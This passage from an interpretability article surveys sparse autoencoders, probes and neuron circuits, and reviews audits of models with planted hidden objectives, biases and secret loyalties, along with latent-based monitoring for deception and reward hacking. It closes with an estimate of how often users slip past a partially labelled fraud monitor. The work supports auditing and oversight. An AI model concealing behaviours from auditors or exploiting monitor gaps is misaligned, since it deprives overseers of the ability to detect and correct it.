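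This score penalizes labels that are too narrow or too broad, and it measures effects on the output instead of activity. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the label | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
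| Dense, general text | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

In the dense models, almost all the apparent successes failed the strictest test. The problem is again choosing the best of many candidates, since the best of 100 guesses will often fit one sample of text by luck.

Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may come from the size of the effects. A sparse model uses far fewer weights, so each one tends to have a larger effect, which is easier to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ranking when they compared weights with similar effects, but the dense models had very few weights with large effects to compare.

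Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models. Some may have had a clear role that a short Python function couldn't describe, such as responding to any mention of a person. The successful labels were mostly simple, for example "the current token is *import* or *from*". They also describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

In one case, labels for individual weights added detail to a neuron's label. A neuron in the Python model seemed to detect numbers. Of its nine nonzero input weights, some mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. "Detects numbers" was a reasonable summary of the neuron's activity, but it left out these differences.

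### Connections that mean nothing

Even if two units have accurate labels, the connection between them may be meaningless. Turner and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 units from a transcoder, which is like an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then calculated each unit's direct effect on every other unit, which they call a virtual weight.

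All these effects pass through a space of only 256 dimensions, so the units' directions have to overlap. This overlap gives many pairs of units a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The model usually doesn't predict "utions" because its other connections outweigh this one. Someone who labelled "IN" from its strongest output connection would get its role wrong.

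Turner and colleagues therefore ranked connections by how much they changed the model's predictions on real text. "Utions" fell far down the list, and "E" rose to second place behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect increased the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3.

This still left too many connections to read. The original model has 2.9 million parameters, while the expanded version has about 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 99% of the total benefit would require 13.6% of these weights, or about 45 million. They suspect that a different choice of units would give a much sparser description. Finding monosemantic units is therefore only part of understanding how a model computes something.

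### Are ordinary neurons sparse enough?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether researchers need SAEs or sparse training to find small circuits. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, on subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated how much each neuron or SAE latent contributed to this preference, kept the top contributors and set the rest to their average values.

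About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behavior almost perfectly, and circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because they used the layer's output, which already mixes the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activity made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

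They also asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. This requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. From the 257 neurons that contributed most, they picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer.

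One neuron had the label "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Adjusting this neuron alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the researchers' 50 questions. The label describes when the neuron fires, and the experiment shows that the neuron also helps the model get from a state to its capital.

These neurons may still be polysemantic. A small circuit for one task shows that few neurons matter for that task, but the same neurons could have unrelated functions in other tasks. The 23 neurons were also the easiest of the 257 to interpret. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers tested circuits by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value. However, they chose neurons by their estimated contributions rather than searching directly for a combination that does well at the task, so they had less opportunity to build an artificial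 circuit.

Ordinary neurons are a sensible place to start for a reviewer who wants to trace a known behavior. They are already part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error and no SAE to train. SAEs would be more valuable if they helped reviewers find something that simpler methods miss.

### Sparse latents against linear probes

The simplest alternative to an SAE is a linear probe. It learns from labelled examples, like the classifiers that Herbst and colleagues trained on small sets of neurons, but it can use every dimension of the model's internal activity. An SAE probe uses only a few latents, and it might generalize better if those latents capture the right concept and leave out accidental features of the examples.

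In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 113 datasets, including conditions where SAEs might have an advantage, such as very few examples, many wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. When examples were few or one class was rare, they picked the method that did best on validation data, and adding SAE probes to the options did not improve the final result on average. With wrong labels or changed test data, validation results would be misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with a linear probe, and the linear probe did better on average.

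A weak baseline could make SAE probes look better. When the SAE probes used every token in a text and the ordinary probes used only the last, the SAE probes beat them on 19.6% of the datasets tested. When the ordinary probes also had a good way to use every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

A label can be accurate on the data tested but too broad for the unit. For example, a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 at separating English sentences with and without the phrase "living room", where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On French translations, it scored 0.64 and didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A reviewer who used this latent to search documents in several languages would miss many mentions of living rooms.

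Some labels were wrong. The latent that best identified places in Italy was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", but its score of 0.989 suggests that it responded to things connected with Italy.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on a task closer to an audit: detecting users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised their requests with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). The test included jailbreaks absent from the training data. A linear probe was almost perfect. The best single latent did worse, even after the team further trained its SAEs on chat conversations. Probes with five or more latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but worse on the new jailbreaks, where the researchers had expected them to have an advantage.

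The team reduced its work on SAEs because of this and other negative findings. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described the team's move away from trying to understand models completely and toward methods it could test on practical safety tasks.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the probe experiments don't test whether an SAE has found the right concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe, because the probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect. "Harmful intent", as a benchmark defines it, may also not be a single concept inside the model. These are fair reasons not to treat the results as a verdict on SAEs, but a reviewer with good labelled examples should still try a linear probe first.

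SAEs should be more useful when a reviewer doesn't know what to look for. Smith and colleagues used their SAE latents to quickly find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as formatting, and then removed those differences. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar problems in their own datasets, but they could also find them with ordinary probes.

### Searching for hidden behavior

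An audit for unknown problems is a better test of this use. Marks and colleagues (2025) described an exercise in which four teams searched a language model for an objective that its developers had hidden. Three teams found it, and some of the four used SAEs.

The result shows that an audit can succeed, but not how much the SAEs contributed. Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs. An outside auditor may not have that data, and an SAE could then matter more.

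*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to these behaviors when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models trained on written documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

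*AuditBench* covers many kinds of behavior, while *How to train your model organism* (2026) concentrates on bias in medical decisions. It tested an auditing agent on 163 models with planted biases. The agent could question each model or request the most active SAE latents, with labels based on clinical text. Each request for this or either of two other internal tools used two turns, which left fewer for questions.

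All three internal tools helped the agent find biases about race, but one of them, steering, made it less successful at finding biases about age. Questioning alone worked best on models whose answers or reasoning often mentioned the bias. An internal tool adds little in those cases, so it is more important to test whether it helps with models that conceal a bias or don't express it in words.

### How one developer uses SAEs

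Anthropic has used SAEs in its safety checks, including an analysis of internal activity in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, explains that Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers then estimated which latents most affected a particular output. The latents' labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

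Anthropic also monitored the later stages of training this way, according to *Section 4b* of the same summary. An automated system regularly sampled transcripts and checked latents related to deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and awareness of being tested.

An audit can reasonably use imperfect labels. If a "deception" latent is active, a person can read the transcript to see whether the label fits. Estimating each latent's effect on the output also helps rule out latents that don't affect it. But neither step reveals deception that activates only unlabelled latents.

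Anthropic is also looking for tools whose output is easier to read. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. In the announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that the results of earlier tools, including SAEs, "don't speak for themselves".

### When a reviewer has labelled only some of the latents

Suppose a monitor has to detect requests for help with fraud. The model's SAE has 50 latents for different kinds of fraud, such as fake invoices, romance scams and stolen cards. A reviewer has found and labelled ten of them. Each label is accurate, so whenever one of the ten latents is active, the request is about fraud.

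The share of fraud requests that the monitor catches depends on how the concept is spread over the latents. The table compares three possibilities.

| Latents labelled | Each request activates one latent, all equally common | Each request activates one latent, some much more common | Each request activates three latents at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 65% | 50% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 85% | 88% |
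| 45 of 50 | 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |

In the middle case, the most common latent appears 50 times as often as the rarest, and the reviewer labels the common ones first. With ten latents labeled, the monitor catches 65% of requests but misses every request of the 40 rarer kinds.

The last column assumes the three latents are unrelated, but a request about fake invoices would probably activate several latents for invoices and accounting. If the reviewer has missed that whole group, the extra latents don't help. Absorption also reduces the overlap, because a specific latent can fire in place of a general one.

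To measure the gap, the reviewer needs to collect fraud requests from another source, such as police reports or past abuse cases, and count how many activate at least one labelled latent. If 65 out of 100 do, the true share is probably between 56% and 74%. The requests must be as varied as those the monitor will face. If they are all in English, the reviewer won't notice if the latents miss French, as the "living room" latent did.

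A monitor with good average coverage can still be easy to evade. If it catches 65% of requests and a user tries five unrelated kinds of fraud, there is an 88% chance that at least one request gets through.
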